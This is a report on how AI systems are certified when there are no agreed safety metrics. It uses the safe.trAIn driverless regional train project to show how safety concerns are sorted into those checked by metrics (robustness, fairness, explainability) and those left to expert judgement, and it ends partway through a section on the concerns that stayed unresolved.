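# Expert judgement in certifying AI systems where no agreed safety metrics exist

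## Safety concerns, requirements and evidence in AI certification

In certification, a body other than the maker confirms that a product meets the rules for its use. When the product contains artificial intelligence (AI), that confirmation rests partly on measurement and partly on expert judgement, meaning a qualified person's assessment of a matter that the available data do not settle. Engineers have agreed on measures for only some properties of an AI system.

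Some safety requirements for AI systems are checked by measurement and others by expert judgement. Engineers in the German research project safe.trAIn worked on a driverless regional train. One component, the track detector, labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Suppose one requirement is that the detector reach a set score on images of track in fog. A tester runs the images through the detector and compares its score with the required value. Another requirement is that the developers justify their choice of model, and that a stated number of independent experts review and approve the justification. This requirement involves no score. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that handles both kinds of requirement.

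### Hazards, concerns and requirements

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a function of the probability and severity associated with a hazard. An obstacle on a railway line is a hazard, and its risk depends on how often obstacles lie there and how bad a collision would be.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers only harm from malfunctions. But a learned component can cause harm without malfunctioning. For example, a detector can miss a person even when the hardware works and the code runs as designed. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The notion of an AI safety concern grew out of that standard. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt et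 al., 2020) uses "safety concern" for an underlying issue that may harm the safety of a system. The term includes causes of wrong outputs and traits that make a neural network hard to assess, such as the difficulty of tracing how it arrives at a prediction.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, defined a safety concern more tightly, as the source of a functional insufficiency in the network, and described how it can lead to harm. In their example, a network has never been trained on one kind of road sign (the concern). The car meets such a sign, which requires it to stop (the triggering condition). The network fails to recognise the sign (the output insufficiency), and the car drives on (the hazardous behaviour). If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, no harm follows, so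 a concern makes harm more likely but not certain.

Schnitzer and colleagues stayed close to the older, wider wording and added that the issue must be specific to AI. The wider wording suits a certifier better because a lack of explainability leaves an assessor with less evidence, even if it never causes a wrong output. Some of the same researchers had earlier used the term "AI hazards". *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) listed 24 of them, from incorrect data labels to poor model design choices, and included matters outside safety, such as privacy. This report uses the term "AI safety concern" from here on.

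A metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system, its data or its development into a number, and a threshold is the value that number must reach. Schnitzer and colleagues chose intersection over union as the metric for the track detector. It is the number of pixels marked as track in both the detector's output and the correct answer, divided by the number marked in at least one of them. If the true track covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 900, 800 of them correctly, the score is 800/1,100, or about 0.73.

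A requirement is verifiable if it is worded so that evidence can show whether it has been met. Requirements that set a threshold on a metric are verifiable, and so are those that demand expert approval, since the approval is either on file or not. With expert approval, however, an outsider can verify only that the experts approved the design. Whether the design is good depends on how far their judgement was correct.

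The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. In SAE J3016, the standard car makers use for the term, these conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

A safety case, also called an assurance case, combines safety concerns, requirements and evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering illustrate the structure with an ordinary electrical product in an article for KAN, a German occupational safety and standardization body. The top claim is that the product is safe. It rests on the premise that the maker has the electrical hazard under control. That premise depends on the power cable being undamaged, which depends on adequate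 insulation. Each premise becomes a new claim until the argument reaches one that a document or test result can support. The safety case also includes assumptions, such as that the user has experience or that currents stay below a certain level.

### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Ordinary software safety depends on a chain of written requirements. Engineers state what the system must do, break this down into requirements for each component, write code to match, and verify each refinement against its specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 assumes a component's safety requirements are complete. The requirements for a component that recognises pedestrians cannot be complete, because rules capture a category like "pedestrian" only in part. This is a reason for training on examples in the first place, but the examples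 do not replace the missing specification, which would cover a potentially infinite set of inputs rather than only those in the training set.

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets a network's parameters, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, by adjusting them to fit the data. There are too many parameters, related in too complex a way, for a person to work out from them what the network will do. Willers and colleagues note that this hampers standard techniques such as fault tree analysis, in which an engineer works backwards from a failure to its causes. Safety also depends more on the training tools. In *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the final report on its part in the train project, the testing company TÜV NORD warns that faults in those tools are harder to discover than in conventional development.

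In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the underlying problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification states. They say it arises because the environment and the system are complex, and because the system takes over decisions that once needed human interpretation. For example, a rule book for train drivers need not explain what a person on the track looks like, but when software replaces the driver, engineers have to give the system that knowledge.

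Machine learning is attractive because a network can learn from examples what nobody managed to write down. According to Burton and colleagues, this spares engineers from deriving the full specification, but they must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent. To show why this is difficult, they give the example of two successive video frames that look the same to a human. In the first, a network assigns a probability of 83% to an object being a pedestrian. In the second, it assigns 26% to a pedestrian and 67% to a road sign.

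The environment is also hard to specify. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a single road intersection. An engineer can list its lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, and can add weather, illumination, colour and texture, but the network receives pixels, and their possible combinations are practically infinite. An operational design domain can therefore describe the relevant part of the world only coarsely, and the world keeps changing after engineers write the description. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets contained none, and a detector would generally have classed their riders as pedestrians.

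Testing alone cannot make up for the lack of agreed safety metrics. Schnitzer and colleagues observe that a conservative approach needs impractically many samples. By a simple statistical calculation, showing with 95% confidence that a detector fails less than once in a million independent trials takes about three million trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions the train will actually meet.

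Established safety standards are considerably less useful for AI than for conventional software. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites a review by Salay and colleagues which found that about 40% of automotive software safety methods did not apply to machine learning models. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has tables that tell engineers which measures to apply for a required level of reliability. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Adler and Kläs judge these tables insufficient for AI. They report that models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many state-of-the-practice measures. An assessor therefore cannot conclude that a system is safe just because its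 developers applied the listed measures.

Engineers can still write precise requirements for a learned component. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues turn a system-level requirement to identify pedestrians into a requirement on the model. Any bounding box (rectangle) that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A tester can check this requirement, but a model that draws no boxes would also meet it. Other requirements therefore have to cover missed pedestrians, and someone has to judge whether the whole set captures what "identify pedestrians" meant.

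### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

Schnitzer and colleagues start from the known ways in which learned components go wrong. If engineers cannot specify and test such a component in the ordinary manner, they can at least go through these one by one and produce evidence that they have dealt with each. The method has four elements:

- a list of the AI safety concerns relevant to the use in question;
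- metrics and mitigation measures, with which engineers gauge and reduce each concern;
- a model of the AI life cycle, which tells them when a concern arises and when to act on it;
- verifiable requirements, which decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

The Landscape is a large table. Each row links one concern to a life-cycle stage, a requirement, a measure and, where useful, a system component, so an auditor can filter for data collection, for example, and see all the related rows.

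The work has four steps, illustrated here by the track detector's robustness. First, a team of AI specialists, domain experts and safety engineers selects the relevant concerns. They start with a published list, remove concerns that do not apply (such as problems with synthetic data if the project uses none) and add any that the use case raises. Lack of robustness, which means that a model behaves unreliably when conditions change, stays on the list because the train runs outdoors.

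Second, the team breaks each concern into goals narrow enough to yield meaningful evidence. Overall robustness is too broad to measure, so Schnitzer and colleagues separated deliberate attacks on the detector from natural variation in its input. They set the attacks aside because the risk analysis had rated their likelihood as negligible. For natural variation, they took six conditions from the operational design domain: sensor noise, bad lighting, external effects on the sensor such as dust or droplets, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometric transformations. Since nobody can show that such a list is complete, they added a search for unknown conditions that degrade performance.

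Third, the team derives verifiable requirements. For the six conditions these take the form

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where Dᵢ is a set of images that represents condition i, PI is the performance indicator (here intersection over union) and vᵢ is the threshold for that condition. A fog requirement is one instance. The decision to leave out attacks also gets a requirement, but one without a number: the developers must supply a written argument, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways must approve it.

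Fourth, the engineers apply the metrics and measures. If a score falls short, they mitigate the problem, for instance by retraining the model on altered images, and measure again. They repeat this until the system meets every requirement.

Even the fog requirement involves considerable judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues give no value for vᵢ and no general rule for setting it, so a team has to choose one based on how likely and how severe the condition is. Real images of some conditions are scarce, so engineers simulate them by altering other real images, and someone must then justify the simulation. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, concede that it may not be possible to determine clearly how a concern affects the safety of the whole system, and that setting the requirements therefore takes expert judgement. Experts do much of their judging before the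 test in the fog case, when they choose the conditions and the threshold, but at the end in the design case, when they give the verdict.

Schnitzer and colleagues treat the method as one part of a safety case that needs other parts. Managing every concern on the list strengthens confidence that the developers have handled the AI-specific problems, but it doesn't give an estimate of the probability that the system will cause harm. They also warn that meeting all the narrow goals may not be enough to meet the broad goal they were broken down from. This weakness is common to safety cases that argue from the top down, and they give no general recipe against it because the right breakdown depends on the use. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the published lists of concerns are not presented as complete.

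Schnitzer and colleagues write of demonstrating the "absence" of AI safety concerns. That word is arguably too strong for a concern like lack of explainability, which is a matter of degree in any deep network. Zeller and Schnitzer also write that concerns must be "sufficiently mitigated", which is more accurate and leaves open who decides what is sufficient.

### Developer, reviewer and assessor

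Some safety concerns stem from human decisions and have no quantitative test. For these, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest in *AI Hazard Management* that the developer justify every decision and action in writing, and that a second person evaluate the document for correctness and meaningfulness.

The expert reviewer is often a group, because a safety engineer may not know the weaknesses of a given network architecture and a machine learning specialist may not know how a train brakes. Reviewers approve arguments, and the same kind of mixed team sets thresholds and decides whether results for one component are adequate for the system.

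An independent assessor, who has no part in the development, examines the finished safety case. In the process that Zeller and Schnitzer describe, the train goes into operation only after this assessment has succeeded. TÜV NORD was the assessor in safe.trAIn, where it examined an example safety case limited largely to the AI questions. It found that assessing a system based on machine learning involves less conformity testing and more individual expert assessment than assessing a conventional system, where the assessor mostly follows rules. The assessor looks much more closely at the particular use and the safety argument made for it.

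## Deciding whether a concern can be measured

A team has to decide whether each AI safety concern on its list can be assessed with a metric or needs expert judgement. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer and colleagues offered a first way to decide by sorting their 24 concerns into three classes. By a count of their list, 11 are technical, 3 are socio-technical and 10 are procedural. Technical concerns are causes of defects in the system itself, and developers can assess them with metrics. Socio-technical concerns also have metrics, but choosing one takes human judgement about social and cultural values. Procedural concerns come from the decisions and actions of the people who build the system, and the classification offers no quantitative method for them.

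### Technical, socio-technical and procedural concerns

Overfitting is a technical concern. A model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples that it becomes unreliable on new ones. To detect this, developers hold some examples back from training and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A track detector that scores 0.95 on its training images and 0.70 on the held-back images has a gap of 0.25. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. Developers can narrow the gap with regularisation, a group of techniques that limit how closely a model fits the details of individual examples. They still have to decide how large a gap they will accept.

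Discriminative data bias is a socio-technical concern that arises when training data represent some groups of people poorly or incorrectly. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard object detectors recognise light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. A tester can calculate a detection rate for each group, but someone has to choose the groups, assign people to them and decide how large a difference is tolerable.

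Poor model design choices are a procedural concern. If a developer picks a type of model that does not suit the problem, the fault lies in the developer's reasoning, which is why the written justification and second reader mentioned earlier are needed. Other procedural concerns include an inadequate operational design domain, an inappropriate degree of automation, a poor understanding of the data and inadequate planning of performance requirements. The last of these covers choosing metrics that do not represent what the system is for, so a reviewer has to assess the choice of metrics even when a result is measured.

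The classes are only a rough guide to whether a concern can be measured. Using test data for training counts as procedural, but a short program can find images that appear in both the training and test sets. Developers can also measure part of a design choice by training two or three alternative models and comparing their scores, although a reviewer must still judge whether those were the right alternatives. Lack of robustness counts as technical, but engineers have many ways to score it and haven't agreed on one.

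Schnitzer and colleagues illustrated the classes with a system for power grids. It looks for high-impedance ground faults, in which current leaks to the ground through a poor conductor and can start a wildfire. A neural network reads voltage and current over time and reports whether a fault is present, and a human operator decides what to do. The researchers simulated their process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions, four hours in all, and worked through four concerns:

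- Discriminative data bias dropped out, because the data held only voltages and currents.
- For robustness, the team would add simulated disturbances to the signals and set a maximum tolerable fall in performance.
- For data drift, meaning a change over time in the data that the system receives, it would regularly compare new data with the training data.
- For transparency to the operator, the researchers concluded that no number was viable. They asked instead what these particular users needed to know, and the answer was a dashboard that reports each detection together with the input data behind it.

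The case provides little evidence because it reports no thresholds or test results. The dashboard is also open to doubt because it shows the operator the signals but not why the network classified them as a fault, and the researchers write that even specialists find these faults difficult to identify. Reviewers might disagree about whether the dashboard provides enough transparency.

### Four checks on a metric

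Even when a metric exists, a team needs grounds for relying on it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) adapts a list of desirable properties from statistics. A metric should be reliable, valid, significant, applicable to different types of model, and monotonic, meaning that a real improvement in the system improves the score. For a practitioner, these reduce to four questions: whether the metric measures the property it is named after, whether repeated measurements agree, whether the metric transfers from one use to another, and whether its value indicates anything about harm.

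The question about the named property concerns construct validity, an idea from psychological testing, where researchers want to measure traits such as personality that they cannot observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it for AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

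BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, shows how construct validity can fail. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that merely reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on many benchmarks and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. A high BBQ score that a developer presents as evidence of low bias may therefore reflect reasoning ability instead.

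Repeated measurements of an unchanged system should agree, whoever takes them. If chance affects the result, Piorkowski and colleagues recommend measuring several times and reporting the average and the spread. Measurements can disagree even when the system always gives the same output. For example, if two people draw the edge of the track differently when they prepare the correct answers, the same track detector gets two different scores.

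Whether a metric transfers between systems matters because certifiers would like to compare systems that have different uses. A fairness score is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and a model behind a company firewall is less exposed to attackers than a public one. Piorkowski and colleagues see a conflict between standard metrics, which allow comparison, and metrics fitted to a system's use, which are more relevant. They leave open the question of how to compare two systems that need different metrics.

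The link to harm is the most important check in a safety case, and a metric can fail it while passing the other three. In the earlier example, the track detector scored 0.73 and missed 200 of the 1,000 track pixels. The score would be the same wherever those 200 pixels were. If they form a thin strip along the rails, the train can probably still locate its path. If they cover the whole far end of the track, the train may fail to connect a distant obstacle with the line ahead.

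*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case with the same structure. The chemotherapy drug bleomycin can leave a patient's lungs indefinitely sensitive to high levels of oxygen, which anaesthetists routinely give. Suppose a language model summarises patient records before surgery, and a tester scores each summary by how many words it shares with a reference text. Leaving out "bleomycin" could be fatal, yet it would lower the score about as much as leaving out any other word. Clegg and colleagues hold that generic benchmarks have no value as evidence in most safety-critical settings, because the severity of an error depends on where it occurs. They propose combining several weighted metrics and sending a case to a human reviewer when the automated evaluators disagree.

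### Explainability

There are many metrics for explainability. Much of the work concerns feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. When a model rejects a loan application, for example, an attribution method might give a past bankruptcy the highest score and the applicant's income a lower one.

Different methods often give different answers about the same refusal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 of them had often met such disagreements. One had seen a method report that a bankruptcy counted towards a refusal while another reported that it counted against it. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the most important inputs on which two explanations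 agree:

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If two explanations each list five inputs and share three, their agreement is 0.6. The researchers found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. These are small samples from one country's companies, but a team that commissions an explanation can easily face the same problem.

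An obvious remedy is to measure which explanation is better, but researchers were slow to do so. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence for its method. They listed 12 properties of a good explanation, including compactness and correctness, and collected ways of measuring them.

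Metrics for a single one of these properties conflict as well. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three metrics for this. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only the inputs named in the explanation remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those inputs are deleted, and a large fall is good. The third metric, infidelity, is the average of

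(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

over many small changes I to the input x. Here s is the model's score and φ is the list of importance numbers. The term φ·I is the change in score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets hold the change that actually occurs. A low value is good.

An invented example shows how two of these metrics can conflict. A model reads a loan application and gives refusal a probability of 0.90. One explanation points to a passage about a bankruptcy and the other to a passage about low income. Keeping only the bankruptcy passage lowers the probability by 0.30, to 0.60, while keeping only the income passage lowers it by 0.60, to 0.30. The bankruptcy explanation therefore scores better on sufficiency, where a smaller fall is better. Deleting the bankruptcy passage lowers the probability by only 0.05, to 0.85, because a third passage, about missed payments, carries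 much the same information. Deleting the income passage lowers it by 0.25, to 0.65, so the income explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, where a larger fall is better.

Neither metric is wrong. Sufficiency is suited to finding what was enough to produce the refusal, and comprehensiveness to finding what the refusal depended on. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order, and they argue that the word "faithful" does not specify how to interpret an explanation as a claim about the model. Explainability therefore fails the construct validity check because it has several meanings, which more precise measurement would not reduce to one.

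A particular use can narrow the choice. American lenders have to give rejected applicants a notice stating the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, and found that the purpose and form of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved. Where several metrics remain plausible, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using more than one and reporting where they disagree. It bases this on a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric was often ranked lowest by another. Reporting the disagreements gives an assessor more information, but someone still has to decide which of them matter.

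### Robustness

Definitions of robustness differ in scope. Schnitzer and colleagues call a system robust if small changes in its input do not greatly change its output. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed, uses the term for systems that behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. A detector could meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second.

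Under either definition, a tester has to choose a list of disturbances before calculating anything. Suppose one track detector scores 0.85 in fog and 0.60 with droplets on the lens, while another scores 0.74 in both conditions. The second is slightly more robust on average, by 0.74 to 0.725. If the team removes droplets from the list because the camera has a wiper, the first leads by 0.11. Fog density and droplet size matter too, since a detector that works in light fog may fail in dense fog. The safe.trAIn requirement avoids averages by setting a separate threshold for each condition, but the result still depends on which conditions the team listed.

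Robustness scores are repeatable because a second tester with the same disturbed images gets the same result. They also have reasonable construct validity if the team names the disturbances and claims robustness only to those. They fail mainly on transfer, since fog and droplets are irrelevant to the power-grid detector, whose engineers have to simulate noise in electrical signals. The experts in both projects left out deliberate attacks because they considered them very unlikely, but that judgement might not hold for a system open to the public.

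The link to harm is also uncertain. Retraining on disturbed data can make a model more robust but less accurate on ordinary data, a trade-off that Schnitzer and colleagues tell developers to check. Suppose retraining raises a detector's score in fog by 0.10 and lowers it in clear weather by 0.02. If 5% of journeys take place in fog, the average score over all journeys falls by 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.014. The retrained detector may still be safer if collisions are much more likely in fog. To decide, the team needs information about the railway that neither score contains.

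### Fairness

Each fairness metric can be clear and repeatable, but the difficulty is choosing one. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70, and some of them conflict mathematically.

Consider a model that flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in group B 20% would. These shares are the base rates. The model treats both groups alike in one respect: it flags 80% of those who would default (the true positive rate) and 20% of those who would repay (the false positive rate). With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

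| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The last row is the model's precision. A flag is right four times out of five in group A and only half the time in group B. In general,

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR),

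where b is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If the two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their precision has to differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a defaulter at all.

The developers could make precision equal by cutting the wrong flags in group B from 160 to 40, so that 160 of 200 flags are correct. Among applicants who would repay, the false positive rate would then be 5% in group B but still 20% in group A. Another metric, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that the model flags. In the original table, these shares are 50% for group A and 32% for group B, so the model fails that metric as well.

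Larger samples would make all these percentages more precise but would not resolve the conflict. An applicant who would repay has reason to care about the false positive rate, while one whom the model has flagged has reason to care about precision. Someone with authority has to decide whose claim takes priority. Lawmakers sometimes settle part of the question. New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools for unequal effects on different groups, but, as Piorkowski and colleagues note, its law sets no threshold for an acceptable result.

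The same choice arises in a safety case for pedestrian detection. A new detector might miss fewer people in every group but widen the gap in miss rates between groups. A team that requires equal miss rates would reject it, while a team that wants the fewest collisions would accept it.

### How often test makers check validity

Explainability, robustness and fairness could be unusually difficult properties. Two large studies of language-model benchmarks suggest that weak grounds for metrics are common.

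Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and automated screening reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

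Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often in benchmarks for alignment, which covers qualities such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so it is unclear whether their results apply in practice.

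The review omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it relies on a single main reviewer for most articles. Two reviewers assessed each article in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Experts therefore agree only in part when they judge whether a metric is valid.

Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models ranked on different benchmarks, running 56 benchmarks and keeping 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different properties should produce less similar orders. Rankings generally agreed across tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, but often did not agree across tests of the same safety property. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting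 unsafe content, the correlation was frequently near zero or negative, so a model that did well on one bias test could do badly on another.

A test's format also affected the rankings. Benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different properties. In an analysis that included both factors, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as being designed to measure the same property.

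Weak correlation between safety tests may reflect the property being tested rather than poor measurement. Desai and colleagues point out that a property can have several parts that need not vary together. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, combines five separate signs. Whichever explanation is right, a requirement such as "The model shall be unbiased according to a recognised benchmark" is too loose, because a developer could choose whichever benchmark the model happens to pass.

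### Which gaps better measurement could close

One reply is that agreed metrics are missing only because the field is young. Piorkowski and colleagues compare AI with refrigerators, for which US law limits energy use in kilowatt hours per year. That limit is part of a system of standards, labels and test procedures that took decades to develop. They conclude that suitable metrics for assessing AI risk are already available and that the next step is to use them. They are more cautious about explainability, where they still see a need for ways to assess a model, especially from the point of view of the people who receive the explanations.

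Standards bodies also treat the gap as work in progress. A January 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists testing methods and metrics among the topics that urgently need AI standards. In February, NIST described a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations among members of an international network of government bodies, and its own draft of best practices was open for public comment. Its March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review, sets out gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for guidance on methods. The EU's AI Act also calls for the development of measurement methods.

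The optimistic reply is strongest for repeatability and precision. *The Singapore Consensus* says that current measurements of AI risk are generally weak in both, and that better methods should reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins. Some of these methods already exist. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, show how to quantify the uncertainty of a benchmark score, separate the sources of variation in it and estimate the difficulty of each test item. An evaluator can use these methods to tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. The 16.0% figure in the review by Bean and colleagues suggests that test makers would close much of this gap by using statistics that are standard in other fields.

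Better measurement could also improve transfer, at least within one industry. Railway engineers could agree on a common set of images showing fog, droplets and darkness at stated intensities, and test every track detector on it. They could also study which errors lead to dangerous braking decisions and give those errors more weight, which would tie the score more closely to harm. Experts would still have to approve and revise the set, but they would do so for the whole industry instead of separately for each product.

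Research will not remove the need to choose between values. It can show a regulator exactly how much precision a lender gives up by making error rates equal, but the regulator still has to choose between the two. Setting thresholds raises the same problem. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) discusses companies' definitions of an AI catastrophe and asks why the threshold should be 10,000 deaths and not 100,000. She regards this as partly a question of who has the authority to put a value on human life. A threshold for a track detector raises a smaller version of the same question because it implies a tolerated rate of missed obstacles.

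Concerns that come from human decisions lie between these cases. For transparency in the power grid, an engineer could count how often operators correctly overrule a false alarm with and without the dashboard. This would measure one effect of transparency and give a reviewer better evidence than a description of the dashboard. It would not show whether operators had the information they needed for a kind of fault that never occurred during the trial. Measurements can also expose a developer's bad choice of model or a team's bad description of the operating conditions, but when they reveal no problem, someone qualified still has to judge whether the team considered the right alternatives.

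## How a driverless train project sorted its concerns

The safe.trAIn project is a fairly complete example of a team sorting AI safety concerns by the evidence available for each. Siemens led the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with funding from Germany's economics ministry. It aimed to reconcile AI methods with the railway's safety requirements and approval procedures. Driverless metros already run on closed lines, but regional trains run through open country, where people, trees and rocks can end up on the track, and so far drivers have had to spot them.

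### Partners and scope

TÜV Rheinland's final report on its part in the project, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), lists 16 partners. They included Siemens and its rail subsidiary Siemens Mobility, software firms, universities, the research organisation Fraunhofer and the German standards institute DIN. The testing companies TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD were also partners, and they assessed the example safety case at the end. The project was due to finish in December 2024, but the partners extended it by three months because test data arrived late.

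The partners wanted to make the general procedure clear, not to produce a complete safety case, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report. They used a prototype with two safety functions: detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the passengers. The prototype combined cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

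Test runs on a working railway are expensive and restricted, so the partners tested the software in a "virtual test field" that fed it real and synthetic sensor data. The real data came from a railway company's site in Berlin, where a test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars.

### Outcomes for the 22 concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer discuss 22 concerns and, where they can, name the evidence that would show the developers have dealt with each. They give no totals, so the numbers below come from a count of their descriptions.

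| Evidence or outcome | Number | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and technical methods | 7 | Discriminative data bias; inaccurate data labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting; over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Process evidence, documentation or established development practice | 8 | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor model design choices; integration issues |
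| Hardware or field tests | 2 | AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
| Mitigation not shown | 4 | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | 1 | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer found a suitable kind of evidence for the 17 concerns in the first three rows. They do not report thresholds or scores, so 17 out of 22 is not a pass rate. For just under a third of the concerns, the evidence comes mainly from metrics and technical methods.

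Inaccurate data labels are one of the concerns in the metrics group. A label is meant to give the correct answer for an image, such as the outline of a person. Meller and colleagues describe how the project divided the goal of accurate labels into three narrower goals and set requirements for each. Automated checks and manual inspections find wrong labels, people correct them, and engineers measure how label accuracy affects the model. The inspectors still need a rule for what counts as correct, for instance when a bush hides half of a person.

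Nobody can calculate what share of real conditions a description of the operational design domain leaves out, so the project relied on process evidence. Siemens Mobility and Fraunhofer adapted a car-industry classification of operating conditions to railways, and the partners set up a procedure for maintaining the description during development. The resulting documents support an argument that the description is sufficiently complete and consistent. Zeller and Schnitzer treat this concern as major because an inadequate description affects the entire development.

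To address AI-related hardware issues, the developers have to test the detector on the computer that the train will carry and show that it produces results fast enough. At 120 km/h a train covers 10 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a slow computer leaves less distance for braking. Engineers can measure this delay much as they would for conventional software.

Concept drift means that the correct answer for the same input changes over time. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it by argument rather than measurement. They expect the obstacles to stay much the same, and they remark that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for people. New kinds of vehicle could appear on the track, as electric scooters did on roads, but these would be new inputs and so count as data drift.

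### Why four concerns stayed open

At least one of the four unresolved concerns, the use of synthetic data, did have metrics. A detector may perform well on computer-generated images but worse on real ones. Researchers have ways to measure this gap, and one of the project's own data-quality metrics can compare real with simulated data. But Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that convincingly shows the problem is absent, and the project could not show this either. This also weakens other evidence, because some results from the virtual test field depend on synthetic data.

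Methods are missing for corner cases, which are rare or unusual situations within the operating conditions. A team would have to find these situations and then show that the detector handles them. The team would also need a monitor that, during operation, reliably recognises scenes unlike anything in the training data.

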